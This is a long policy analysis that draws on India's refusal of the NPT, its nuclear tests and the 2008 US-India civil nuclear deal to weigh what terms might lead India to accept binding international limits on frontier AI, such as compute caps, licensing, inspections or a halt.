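# What could bring India to accept binding international limits on frontier AI

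## The limits under discussion and India's objection to unequal treaties

No treaty yet limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the Indian government has not said what would persuade it to join one. A limit that leaves out a country as large as India may not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They expect a deal between the United States and China alone to hold only until the next closest country catches up, probably within a couple of years.

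India has faced a similar choice over nuclear technology. Since 1968 it has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it has built nuclear weapons. But in 2008 it accepted inspections at many of its civil reactors in exchange for nuclear trade. Inferences about India's terms for AI are mostly based on that history.

### What a treaty could limit

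A binding limit is a restriction on building or using AI that a state accepts as a legal obligation. Proposed limits fall into four broad kinds: a cap on the computing power used in training, a licence or test before release, inspection of data centres, and a temporary halt.

The compute cap is the easiest limit to express in numbers. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and the size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. That ceiling is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By their figures, the first took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the second about 5 × 10^24.

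Better algorithms make any fixed compute cap less effective over time. The draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Without those restrictions, a treaty would have to keep lowering its cap to hold ability constant, and each reduction would extend the limits to countries with less hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained treaty language, including a statement that human-level AI should wait until the international community is confident of controlling it.

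Under licensing, a developer needs permission from a regulator, which examines the model and can refuse it, much as a medicines agency can refuse a drug. Treaty drafts often place this check before training starts rather than at release. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals require an authority's approval before training, and two require licences for developers or users. For a country in India's position, much would depend on whether a national or a foreign regulator issues the licence.

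Inspection of data centres is more common in the drafts. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards (inspections and accounting) check that declared nuclear facilities serve only permitted purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and not continuous. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips rather than making periodic visits, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspection only checks compliance with other rules, but governments may find it harder to accept than a cap because it puts foreign officials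 inside their buildings.

A halt stops frontier development for a time, and proposals differ on how it should end. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming safely. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. In Finke's scenario, the NATO members and China sign first and then press other states to follow. India would therefore be pressed to join a treaty whose text was already settled and which froze the leading states' advantage at the date of signing.

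These kinds can be combined, and the draft by Scher and colleagues contains a version of each. It also gives authority over the arrangement to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might join later, but the draft doesn't guarantee any of them a place.

### Where talks stand in December 2026

None of the limits under discussion is international law. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he asked states to develop it within a year and to back it with credible, independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its contents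 as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rules.

That list includes neither a compute cap nor a halt. The next day Guterres asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he used the looser word "framework". The UN proposal is therefore closest to testing with outside evaluation, and it may not be a treaty. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request for most of its year.

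Other recent agreements are voluntary. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the one that AI executives signed with President Trump in September as mainly self-regulation. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. If governments adopted that condition, those who rejected the principles could lose market access even though the text has no legal force.

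Participants at the summit also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most AI compute. The NPT offered a similar exchange almost sixty years earlier, technology in return for restraint.

### The treaty India refused in 1968

The NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, divides states into two classes. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China first tested a device in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state,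 even if it has built nuclear weapons since the cutoff.

Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help others get them, but they don't have to open their own facilities to inspection. In return for restraint, Article IV recognises a right to civil nuclear energy and to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any of the five can block a change to the cut-off date.

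In 1965 India joined a small group of non-aligned countries, states outside both Cold War blocs, in proposing that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals if everyone else agreed not to build any. In a 1998 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the Indian government said the nuclear powers had refused "this balance of rights and obligations". The UN General Assembly had also set five principles in 1965 for negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including that it should contain an acceptable balance of mutual obligations and be a step towards disarmament.

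On 5 April 1968 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the lower house of parliament that India would be "guided entirely by our self-enlightenment and the considerations of national security". When the General Assembly voted on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that June, India was one of 21 states that abstained, according to the roll call in the IAEA's bulletin. Argentina, Brazil and France also abstained but joined the treaty in the 1990s, while India still has not.

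India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for strategic reasons as well as on principle. According to the 1998 statement, India sought security guarantees in the 1960s, after a war with China and then China's first nuclear test, but the countries it approached refused. *NPT@50*, a brief from IDSA, a government-funded defence institute in New Delhi, draws on three Indian documents from 1968. These show strategic considerations alongside the language of third-world rights, and they show that India had decided to reject the treaty before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft that March.

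The timing can support two readings. India may have already decided to keep a nuclear option, in which case no improvement in the text would have won it over. Or it may have been rejecting the division of states into two classes, which it had already seen in the earlier drafts of 1967. An AI treaty that treated India as an equal would satisfy a government that objected to unequal treatment, but might do nothing to win over one that wanted to keep the option of developing the restricted technology.

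### The 1974 test and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it, and exporting countries concluded that the treaty alone could not stop civil technology from being used to make a bomb. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export rules in 1978. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which decides by consensus.

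In 1992 the NSG's members tightened their rules, agreeing to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. They used the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which covers only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India therefore counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under a treaty it had never signed, and it could not meet the condition without giving up its weapons programme.

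The Indian strategist Chellaney, in *The Butterfly Chase*, describes the result as "a rising tide of technology sanctions for the next quarter-century". He argues that India waited too long and could have "beaten the NPT trap" by testing in the mid-1960s, before the cut-off. That is one hawkish commentator's opinion, but an AI treaty that sorts states by what they have built by a certain date would give a government that remembers the 1967 cut-off a reason to train a large model first.

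### Jaswant Singh and "nuclear apartheid"

India tested nuclear devices again in 1998, three on 11 May and two on 13 May, according to *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper the government laid before parliament that month. Jaswant Singh, senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, published the best-known defence of the tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. His essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), put India's case against the whole non-proliferation system. Indian criticism of that system includes three separate complaints, about fixed privilege, disarmament and technology, and the essay develops two of them.

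Singh objects to privilege, arguing that India could not accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which Singh calls a "closed club". Being a nuclear-weapon state, he writes, is a fact about a country and not "a status for others to grant". He also objects to unequal protection. He observes that NATO and its partners, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia all lived under some power's nuclear protection, and that China had its own weapons, while Africa and southern Asia were left out. His title likens these "differentiated standards of national security" to apartheid. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a treaty under which allies of the leading states kept assured access to frontier models and India did not.

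Singh bases his argument about disarmament on the extension of the NPT. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they made it permanent, without conditions, while the five nuclear-weapon states were, in his words, "busily modernizing their nuclear arsenals". Singh argues that this turned a temporary inequality into a lasting one and left India no option but to weaponise openly. A government that accepts this account would have reason to ask who decides when any "temporary" halt to AI ends.

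Singh's essay hardly mentions the denial of technology. He comes closest when he protests that nuclear powers passed weapons technology to "preferred clients", meaning chiefly China's help to Pakistan, but that is a complaint about too little control. Other writers, such as Chellaney, do express the grievance over denial, and its opponents confirm that the restrictions were meant to hurt. The Wisconsin Project's *Stop Exporting Nuclear Technology*, an American argument for denying exports to Indian and Pakistani organisations after the 1998 tests, predicted "howls of pain" from both countries and urged Congress to ignore them. The distinction matters because trade can resolve a complaint about technology while leaving the division of states into classes unchanged.

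Singh's remedy was "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament or equal security for the entire world", meaning that either everyone accepts the restriction or India may have what the privileged states have. He did not reject binding limits as such, and pointed out that India was an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons.

His essay is advocacy, written for an American audience by a senior adviser to the prime minister who had just ordered the tests. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal dismissed the principled arguments as a cover and argued that India had been safer before May 1998 than a decade earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* gives a mixed explanation: Indian leaders had come to agree that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and the public had a "thirst for international recognition".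 The essay is therefore better evidence of which terms an Indian government could defend at home than of why India acted.

### Why the 2008 deal is the precedent

Ten years after the tests, India got something close to the second of Singh's alternatives, at least in trade. In September 2008 the NSG let its members sell civil nuclear goods to India although it remained outside the NPT, and India put part of its nuclear programme under permanent inspection. India received an exception to the consequences of the treaty's classes, though the classes themselves did not change. This is the clearest case of India accepting new restraints on a powerful technology after rejecting the main treaty as unequal, so the terms of the 2008 arrangement are the natural first guide to what India might ask for on AI.

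A single bargain could be misleading, though, but it can be checked against other evidence: what the deal delivered, which other treaties India joined or refused, what its officials have said about AI since 2023, how India reacted when a US order forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in June 2026, and which of the proposed thresholds Indian developers would reach. Signed texts and votes are the strongest of this evidence. Speeches show what a government wants others to hear. Calculations based on the thresholds can show what India would give up under a limit, but not what it would accept in return.

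## The 2008 nuclear deal, term by term

The 2008 deal consists of seven documents, written between July 2005 and October 2008. It needed more than one treaty because Congress, the NSG and the IAEA's board all had to consent. American law barred significant nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that lacked safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the NSG's 1992 rule set the same condition for exports by its 45 members. India also had no agreement that let the IAEA inspect the power reactors India had designed itself.

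### The joint statement of July 2005

The White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* outlined the deal on 18 July 2005. In it, Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. This phrase, which is not a category in the NPT, let Bush place India among the leading nuclear countries without calling it a nuclear-weapon state. He promised to ask Congress to change US law and to work with other governments to change international rules.

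Singh promised that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards "voluntarily". It would also sign an Additional Protocol, a supplement to a safeguards agreement that normally gives inspectors more information and wider access. India would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. It would not export technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to countries that lacked it; either process can yield bomb material. It would align its export controls with those of the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles.

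Much of this was already Indian policy. By March 2006 the foreign ministry counted the export controls, the moratorium and the restraint on sensitive exports among commitments India had "already fulfilled". The difficult commitment that remained was separating the facilities, and India wrote the separation plan itself.

### The separation plan of 2006

Singh told the lower house in March 2006 that he and Bush had agreed on the plan (Parliament of India, 2006). Under its text, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2006), India would offer 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, for safeguards between 2006 and 2014. The 22 did not include its breeder reactors, which are designed to make more fissile material than they consume. The share of generating capacity under safeguards would rise from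 19% to 65%.

*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, counts six of the 14 reactors as already under safeguards, including two that Russia was building at Kudankulam. The new concession was the other eight of the 14, which were Indian-designed reactors of 220 megawatts each. India kept another eight reactors outside safeguards. Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, calculated that these could produce enough weapons-grade plutonium for more than 2,000 bombs, though no Indian analyst had proposed an arsenal anywhere near that size.

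India also declined safeguards on its two breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, one running and one under construction, saying the technology was still at the research stage. But it agreed to close in 2010 the CIRUS research reactor, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The civilian list also included nine research institutes that the ministry described as "safeguards-irrelevant", among them a cancer centre and an institute of mathematics.

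The plan classed a facility as civilian if India determined that it was not relevant to the weapons programme. Even a facility with no military work could stay off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger strategic site. India also kept "the sole right" to decide which future reactors were civilian. The ministry explained that India's weapons programme had grown out of its power research, so the two had never been properly separate. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the plan would really separate them, because reactors on the military side would keep supplying the electricity grid. The Government of India's *India’s final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2007) gives the full plan, including the specific reactors and their dates.

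India could choose which reactors to declare civil, but in the State Department's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice*, Rice told the Senate that the others "cannot legitimately receive nuclear fuel" from any party to the NPT. Any reactor India kept from the inspectors would have to run on Indian uranium. The deal therefore gave India a reason to declare more reactors civil, but gave no one the power to make it do so.

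### The Hyde Act of 2006

The U.S. Congress' *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006) let the president exempt India from several requirements of American nuclear law. First he had to determine that seven things had happened:

1. India had produced a credible separation plan and declared its civil facilities to the IAEA.
2. India and the IAEA had settled an agreement for permanent safeguards on those facilities.
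3. They were making substantial progress on an Additional Protocol.
4. India was working with the United States towards a treaty on fissile material.
5. It was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.
6. It was securing its nuclear technology through export controls.
7. The NSG had agreed by consensus to allow the trade.

Six of the seven terms restate or build on promises Singh made in 2005. The seventh required the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which gave every member of the group a veto over India's deal with the United States.

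Congress also wanted India's help against Iran's nuclear programme. The Senate's version made that help a condition of the exemption, but the final Act reduced it to a policy goal and a subject for the president's annual reports. Section 106 caused more trouble. It ends the exemption if the president determines that India has exploded a nuclear device.

### The 123 Agreement

The US and Indian governments' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* is known as the 123 Agreement, after the section of US law that requires such agreements. Negotiators settled the text in July 2007, and the two foreign ministers signed it on 10 October 2008. It includes Bush's compliment to India by describing the parties as "two States possessing advanced nuclear technology".

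Article 2.4 protects India's weapons programme. The U.S. and Indian governments agreed that nothing in the treaty would affect nuclear activities outside safeguards, or hinder military facilities that either country had developed independently. In turn, India agreed not to use American material or equipment, or anything produced with them, for weapons or any other military purpose.

India also won advance consent to reprocess spent American fuel. This mattered because India's long-term plan was to recover plutonium from ordinary reactors and burn it in breeders. The consent would take effect only after India built a new reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards and the two governments agreed on procedures for it. Talks on those procedures had to begin within six months of a request and finish within a year.

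India did not get enrichment or reprocessing technology itself. The United States could transfer it only by amending the treaty, and the State Department told Congress it had no plans to negotiate an amendment.

### The safeguards agreement, the waiver and India's statement

The IAEA's board approved the inspection terms on 1 August 2008, and they came into force the following May. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India notifies the agency of each facility it decides to place under safeguards, "on the basis of its sole determination". Once a facility is added, safeguards on it end only when India and the agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

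The more nuclear material a reactor handles, the more often inspectors may visit, from no routine visits at the smallest sites to access at all times at the largest. If India considers design information sensitive, the inspectors must study it in India. The Additional Protocol that India signed in 2009 is much less demanding. The Congressional Research Service found that it required India to provide information only about nuclear exports and omitted most of the standard text.

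The waiver came last, on 6 September 2008. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows the group's members to sell nuclear goods to India for use in civil facilities under safeguards. The members based the decision on a list of steps that India had "voluntarily taken", which closely follows the list from July 2005. They also asked the group's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which India had promised to follow, but gave it no vote on them.

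The waiver refers to commitments that India had repeated the day before in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008). The minister wrote that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". He affirmed that India would not use nuclear weapons first and would not be a source of sensitive technologies. He said India would also work for a fissile material treaty, provided it was "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable".

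| | Term | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| **India gave** | Permanent safeguards on 14 of 22 power reactors | Eight were new; six were already covered |
| | An Additional Protocol | Covers information on nuclear exports |
| | Export controls matching the suppliers' rules | Largely in place by 2006 |
| | A continued moratorium on tests | Voluntary, so India can end it |
| **India got** | Trade in reactors and fuel | Only for facilities under safeguards |
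| | Recognition as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology | No change of class under the NPT |
| | US consent to reprocess spent fuel | Only in a new plant under safeguards |
| **India kept** | Its nuclear weapons | No limit on their number |
| | Eight power reactors outside safeguards | No imported fuel for them |
| | Its existing breeder programme | Future civilian breeders would come under safeguards |
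| | The right to classify future reactors | Only a civilian label brings imports |

### How the fuel assurances work

India had already seen an American fuel guarantee fail. A 1963 agreement promised fuel for the two reactors at Tarapur, a guarantee that other American nuclear agreements reportedly lacked. The United States still stopped its nuclear exports to India a few years after India's 1974 nuclear test. In the new deal, India asked for several protections, each to apply if the one before it failed. It first set them out in the separation plan, and the negotiators copied them almost word for word into Article 5.6 of the 123 Agreement.

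The first protection is a choice of sellers. The United States committed to seek changes in its own law and in the NSG's practice so that India would have "reliable, uninterrupted and continual access to fuel supplies from firms in several nations". If one seller withdrew, India could buy from another. The United States also agreed to join India in seeking a separate fuel supply agreement with the IAEA.

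Under the next term, the United States would support an Indian effort to build a strategic fuel reserve against any supply disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors". The treaty does not specify the reserve's size. In the Hyde Act, the U.S. Congress had declared that any such reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean far less than a lifetime's supply. The State Department told Congress that the two governments had never discussed what that phrase meant.

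If supply failed anyway, the two governments would jointly convene a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it. But under the Hyde Act, if American exports to India stop under US law, it is US policy to try to prevent other countries from supplying India instead. The treaty and the statute therefore conflicted in the case India feared most, a deliberate American cut-off.

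The last protection is in the safeguards agreement, under which India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel stops. Nobody has defined these measures. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, described them in July 2008 as "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics feared that India would take reactors out of safeguards and run them on uninspected fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, replied that the specific clauses on ending safeguards override general language. The corrective measures appear only in the preamble, which supports his reading.

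In the preamble, India and the IAEA recorded that access to the international fuel market was "an essential basis" of India's consent to inspection. The agreement also requires India to report any disruption at a listed facility that results from a breach of India's supply arrangements. If a supplier breached those arrangements, India could point to both provisions before taking any corrective measure.

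The treaty provides that permanent safeguards and the clause on corrective measures will survive its termination, but not the American commitments on the reserve and the friendly suppliers. Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball (2008), in *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions*, judged the assurances political and not legally binding. All three opposed an unconditional exemption for India, but the State Department's own answers support their reading. The department called the assurances "important Presidential commitments" that the United States intended to uphold, consistent with US law.

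### What would follow a new test

India would not give up its right to test nuclear weapons, and the US Congress would not fund, fuel or excuse a test, so the negotiators left any mention of testing out of the 123 Agreement. Under Article 14, either side can end the agreement on a year's notice, and can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. It can then demand its equipment and material back, but must compensate the other side. Before cooperation ends, both must consider whether the trouble arose from "a changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. India could cite that provision if it tested in response to a test by Pakistan or China.

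The two governments explained these clauses differently. Singh told the lower house in August 2007 that detailed fuel assurances were "reflected in full" in the agreement, according to the Indian news site Rediff. In January 2008 the State Department answered 45 questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and asked it to keep the answers secret. The chairman, Howard Berman, released them that September, two days before the NSG met. *US would stop nuke trade if India tests bomb* (Klug 2008) reports that the assurances covered only disruptions "through no fault of India's own", such as a trade war, and were not meant "to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". American critics said the secrecy had protected the deal from publicity that could have killed it in India.

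The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) accused the Bush administration of repudiating what it had signed. He argued that the agreement covers "all disruptions regardless of cause", including those India brings on itself. He is right about the wording of Article 5.6, but Article 2.1 requires each side to carry out the treaty in accordance with its national laws, and American law ends exports after a nuclear test. The U.S. Congress' *Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India* (2008) reinforces this by making the agreement subject to the Hyde Act.

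The waiver is no clearer about nuclear tests. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported the day after the decision that the text doesn't mention them directly. If a member believes circumstances require it, the group will meet and act under paragraph 16 of its guidelines, which does mention the explosion of a nuclear device. But a collective cut-off would need consensus, so one member that wanted to keep selling could block it. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void". Two days earlier, a spokesman for India's ruling Congress Party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if the national interest required it.

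India therefore has no treaty obligation to refrain from testing. A test would very probably end nuclear trade with the United States, and might end it with other countries. Vagueness on this point allowed both governments to sign, but left the question to be settled in a crisis.

### What each side wanted

India's nuclear power programme was small. India's Ministry of External Affairs counted 15 working reactors with 3.04 gigawatts of capacity, 2.8% of the national total. China had more than twice that capacity with only nine reactors. India's target was 20 gigawatts by 2020, which would have taken about 77 more reactors of its usual 220-megawatt design. Foreign models of 1,000 megawatts or more would have cut the number to 17 or fewer.

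Fuel was the tighter constraint. India has about 1% of the world's known uranium. That was ample for its weapons, which need far less than a fleet of power stations, so the export ban mostly hurt electricity generation. Existing reactors also seem to have been running well below capacity. India's nuclear capacity has a little more than doubled since 2007, while output more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2024–25, so each gigawatt now yields at least a third more electricity. Better maintenance or newer reactors could explain some of the difference, but the most likely main cause is the earlier shortage of uranium.

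Status mattered too. The Indian analyst Chari (2006) wrote in *Parsing the Separation Plan* that India had "gained recognition as a quasi nuclear weapon state" without joining the NPT or accepting safeguards on its whole programme.

The United States had mostly strategic reasons for the deal. In the Hyde Act, Congress endorsed nuclear trade with a country outside the NPT if it was a democracy with a record of responsible behaviour and a foreign policy "congruent to that of the United States". The trade was also meant to bring more Indian support for American aims, especially over Iran. Many commentators believed that Bush also wanted India as a counterweight to China. The Act's statements of policy mention China only once, in a call for China, India and Pakistan to stop making fissile material for weapons.

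The United States also stood to gain commercially. In a letter of September 2008, India's foreign secretary said India intended to buy American reactors with at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity, provided the commercial terms were acceptable. That was more than three times India's total nuclear capacity in 2006.

### Winning over the suppliers

The United States first showed the NSG a draft exemption in March 2006. That version allowed a country to sell to India only if it was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. After consulting India, American officials replaced this condition with a duty to consult. The group discussed the weaker draft on 21 and 22 August 2008 without reaching agreement. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust and constructive" in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008).

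*In Secret Letter, Tough* (Kessler, 2008) reports that about 20 governments proposed more than 50 amendments. Most of the resistance came from smaller states and centred on demands to end trade if India conducted a nuclear test and to ban the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India wanted a "clean" exemption without conditions. On 4 September, Squassoni and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that the group would decide soon.

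Two days later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American draft by consensus, as its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. Several governments said afterwards that Mukherjee's statement of 5 September had persuaded them, though the Congressional Research Service pointed out that it contained no new commitments. It may have mattered because it was a formal Indian statement to the group, which reluctant governments could cite at home. WILPF, a women's peace organisation opposed to the waiver, attributed the decision to American "strong-arm pressure" on six governments. Both accounts could be true, since a government under pressure has more use for a statement it can cite.

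The objectors got some of what they wanted, indirectly. Sales of sensitive technology stayed under older guidelines that urge restraint, and Ireland put on record its understanding that no member intended to make such sales. Mukherjee told Indians on the day of the decision that they could now resume "full civil nuclear cooperation" (Mukherjee, 2008, *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*).

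### Winning over New Delhi

India's executive can conclude international agreements without a vote of Parliament. The 123 Agreement needed only cabinet approval in India, while in the US the House approved it by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. India's Parliament must still pass any domestic law that a treaty requires, and it can bring down a government that signs a treaty it dislikes.

Singh's coalition came close to that. It depended on the Left Front, a group of communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal, and for months the government delayed its talks with the IAEA to avoid a break. In November 2007 the Left agreed to let the talks begin, on the understanding that the results would go to a joint committee before the agency's board. The committee last met on 25 June 2008 and never saw the text. On 9 July the IAEA circulated the agreement to its board at India's request,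 and four Left parties withdrew their support the same day.

The government then had to prove that it still had a majority. On 22 July it won a vote of confidence by 275 to 256, with defections from several parties. It would have lost if ten more members had switched sides. The deal had caused the vote, but parliament was not voting to ratify it. The largest opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party, said it would try to renegotiate the deal if it returned to power. The coalition strengthened its position at the 2009 general election, so the deal did it no lasting harm with voters.

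An Indian prime minister could accept a binding limit on AI the same way, without asking Parliament to approve the treaty. The practical check would be the allies that keep the government in office.

### What one negotiation can show about a state's terms

India signed, so its government must have preferred this package to continued exclusion, but signing alone does not show which terms it needed. It might have settled for less, and some terms may have remained only because nobody contested them.

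India's concessions are more informative. It accepted fuel promises that no court could enforce, a reprocessing right that depended on a plant it had yet to build, and consultation where it might have wanted a vote. It did not give way on the classification of reactors or on the breeders, and it refused a legal ban on testing. This suggests that India cared more about controlling its own programme than about the legal strength of what it received. It may have tolerated weak promises of access because it could still choose which facilities to put at risk.

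Another explanation is that the United States did not push very hard. Bush wanted the agreement before he left office, and his officials softened the NSG draft after talking to India. If so, the terms reflect what a determined sponsor was willing to obtain for India, and a regime without such a sponsor might have to offer India more or proceed without India.

Under the deal, India opened some reactors to inspectors but accepted no limit on its weapons or on the fissile material it made for them. A cap on training AI models would restrict the technology itself, so the 2008 deal does not show what India would want in return for accepting one.

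## What the nuclear deal delivered after 2008

India got its uranium within about two years of the waiver. By December 2026 it still had no American reactor from the deal and no vote in the NSG.

### Fuel for the existing reactors

Before 2008, India could import fuel only if a supplier was willing to argue with the rest of the NSG. Russia had fuelled the two reactors at Tarapur since 2001, but it stopped in late 2004 in deference to the group and did not agree to resume until March 2006. A uranium shortage reduced the performance of India's reactors between 2008 and 2010, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, an industry reference page.

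Contracts came quickly after the waiver. India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament that the country signed with the French company Areva in 2008, with Russian and Kazakh suppliers in 2009 and with an Uzbek one in 2013. India imported 18,843 tonnes of uranium between 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to the department's *परमाणु ऊर्जा उत्पादन* (2026), a written reply on nuclear output. Most of it seems to have come from Kazakhstan and Canada. Over three recent years, Kazakhstan's state company supplied 4,558 tonnes, Canada's Cameco 2,988 and Russia's TVEL 57, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates*.

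India therefore has several suppliers, as the fuel assurances promised, though none is American. It also keeps a strategic reserve of imported uranium for its safeguarded heavy-water reactors, according to a government reply in Parliament. Whether friendly suppliers would step in after a cut-off is untested.

The deal had a large effect on electricity generation. India's reactors generated 17.0 terawatt-hours in 2007–08, before the deal, and 56.7 in 2024–25. Reactors using imported fuel produced 39.2 of the later total. The rest produced 17.5, barely more than the whole fleet had in 2007–08, so nearly all the growth came from reactors on imported fuel. The fleet ran at about 48% of its theoretical maximum in 2007–08 and about 80% in 2024–25, excluding a reactor that joined the grid two weeks before the end of that year.

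India would have generated some of this electricity without the deal. Two Russian reactors at Kudankulam come from a 1988 agreement under which Russia supplies their fuel for life. They make up just under a third of the capacity running on imported fuel, so they probably account for about 12 of the 39.2 terawatt-hours. The other 27 depended much more on the deal, because the NSG's 1992 rule had blocked most of those fuel sales. Without the deal, India would still have run some of these reactors on its own uranium, at lower power.

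### The reactors that did not come

In 2007 the prime minister called India's target of 20 gigawatts by 2020 "modest" and said that international cooperation could double it. In 2009 the state nuclear operator aimed for 60 gigawatts by 2032, two-thirds of it from pressurised-water reactors, the type that foreign companies mostly sell. India had 6.78 gigawatts in 2020 and has 8.78 now. Another 700-megawatt reactor, Rajasthan 8, started its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026 and will bring the total to 9.48 gigawatts once it enters service, according to Prokerala's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026).

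Capacity was 4.02 gigawatts in 2007–08. These reactors account for the whole increase of 4.76 gigawatts since then:

| Reactors added | Capacity (MW) | Design | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 2,000 | Russian, agreed in 1988 | Imported |
| Kakrapar 3 and 4, Rajasthan 7 | 2,100 | Indian | Imported |
| Rajasthan 5 and 6 | 440 | Indian | Imported |
| Kaiga 4 | 220 | Indian | Domestic |

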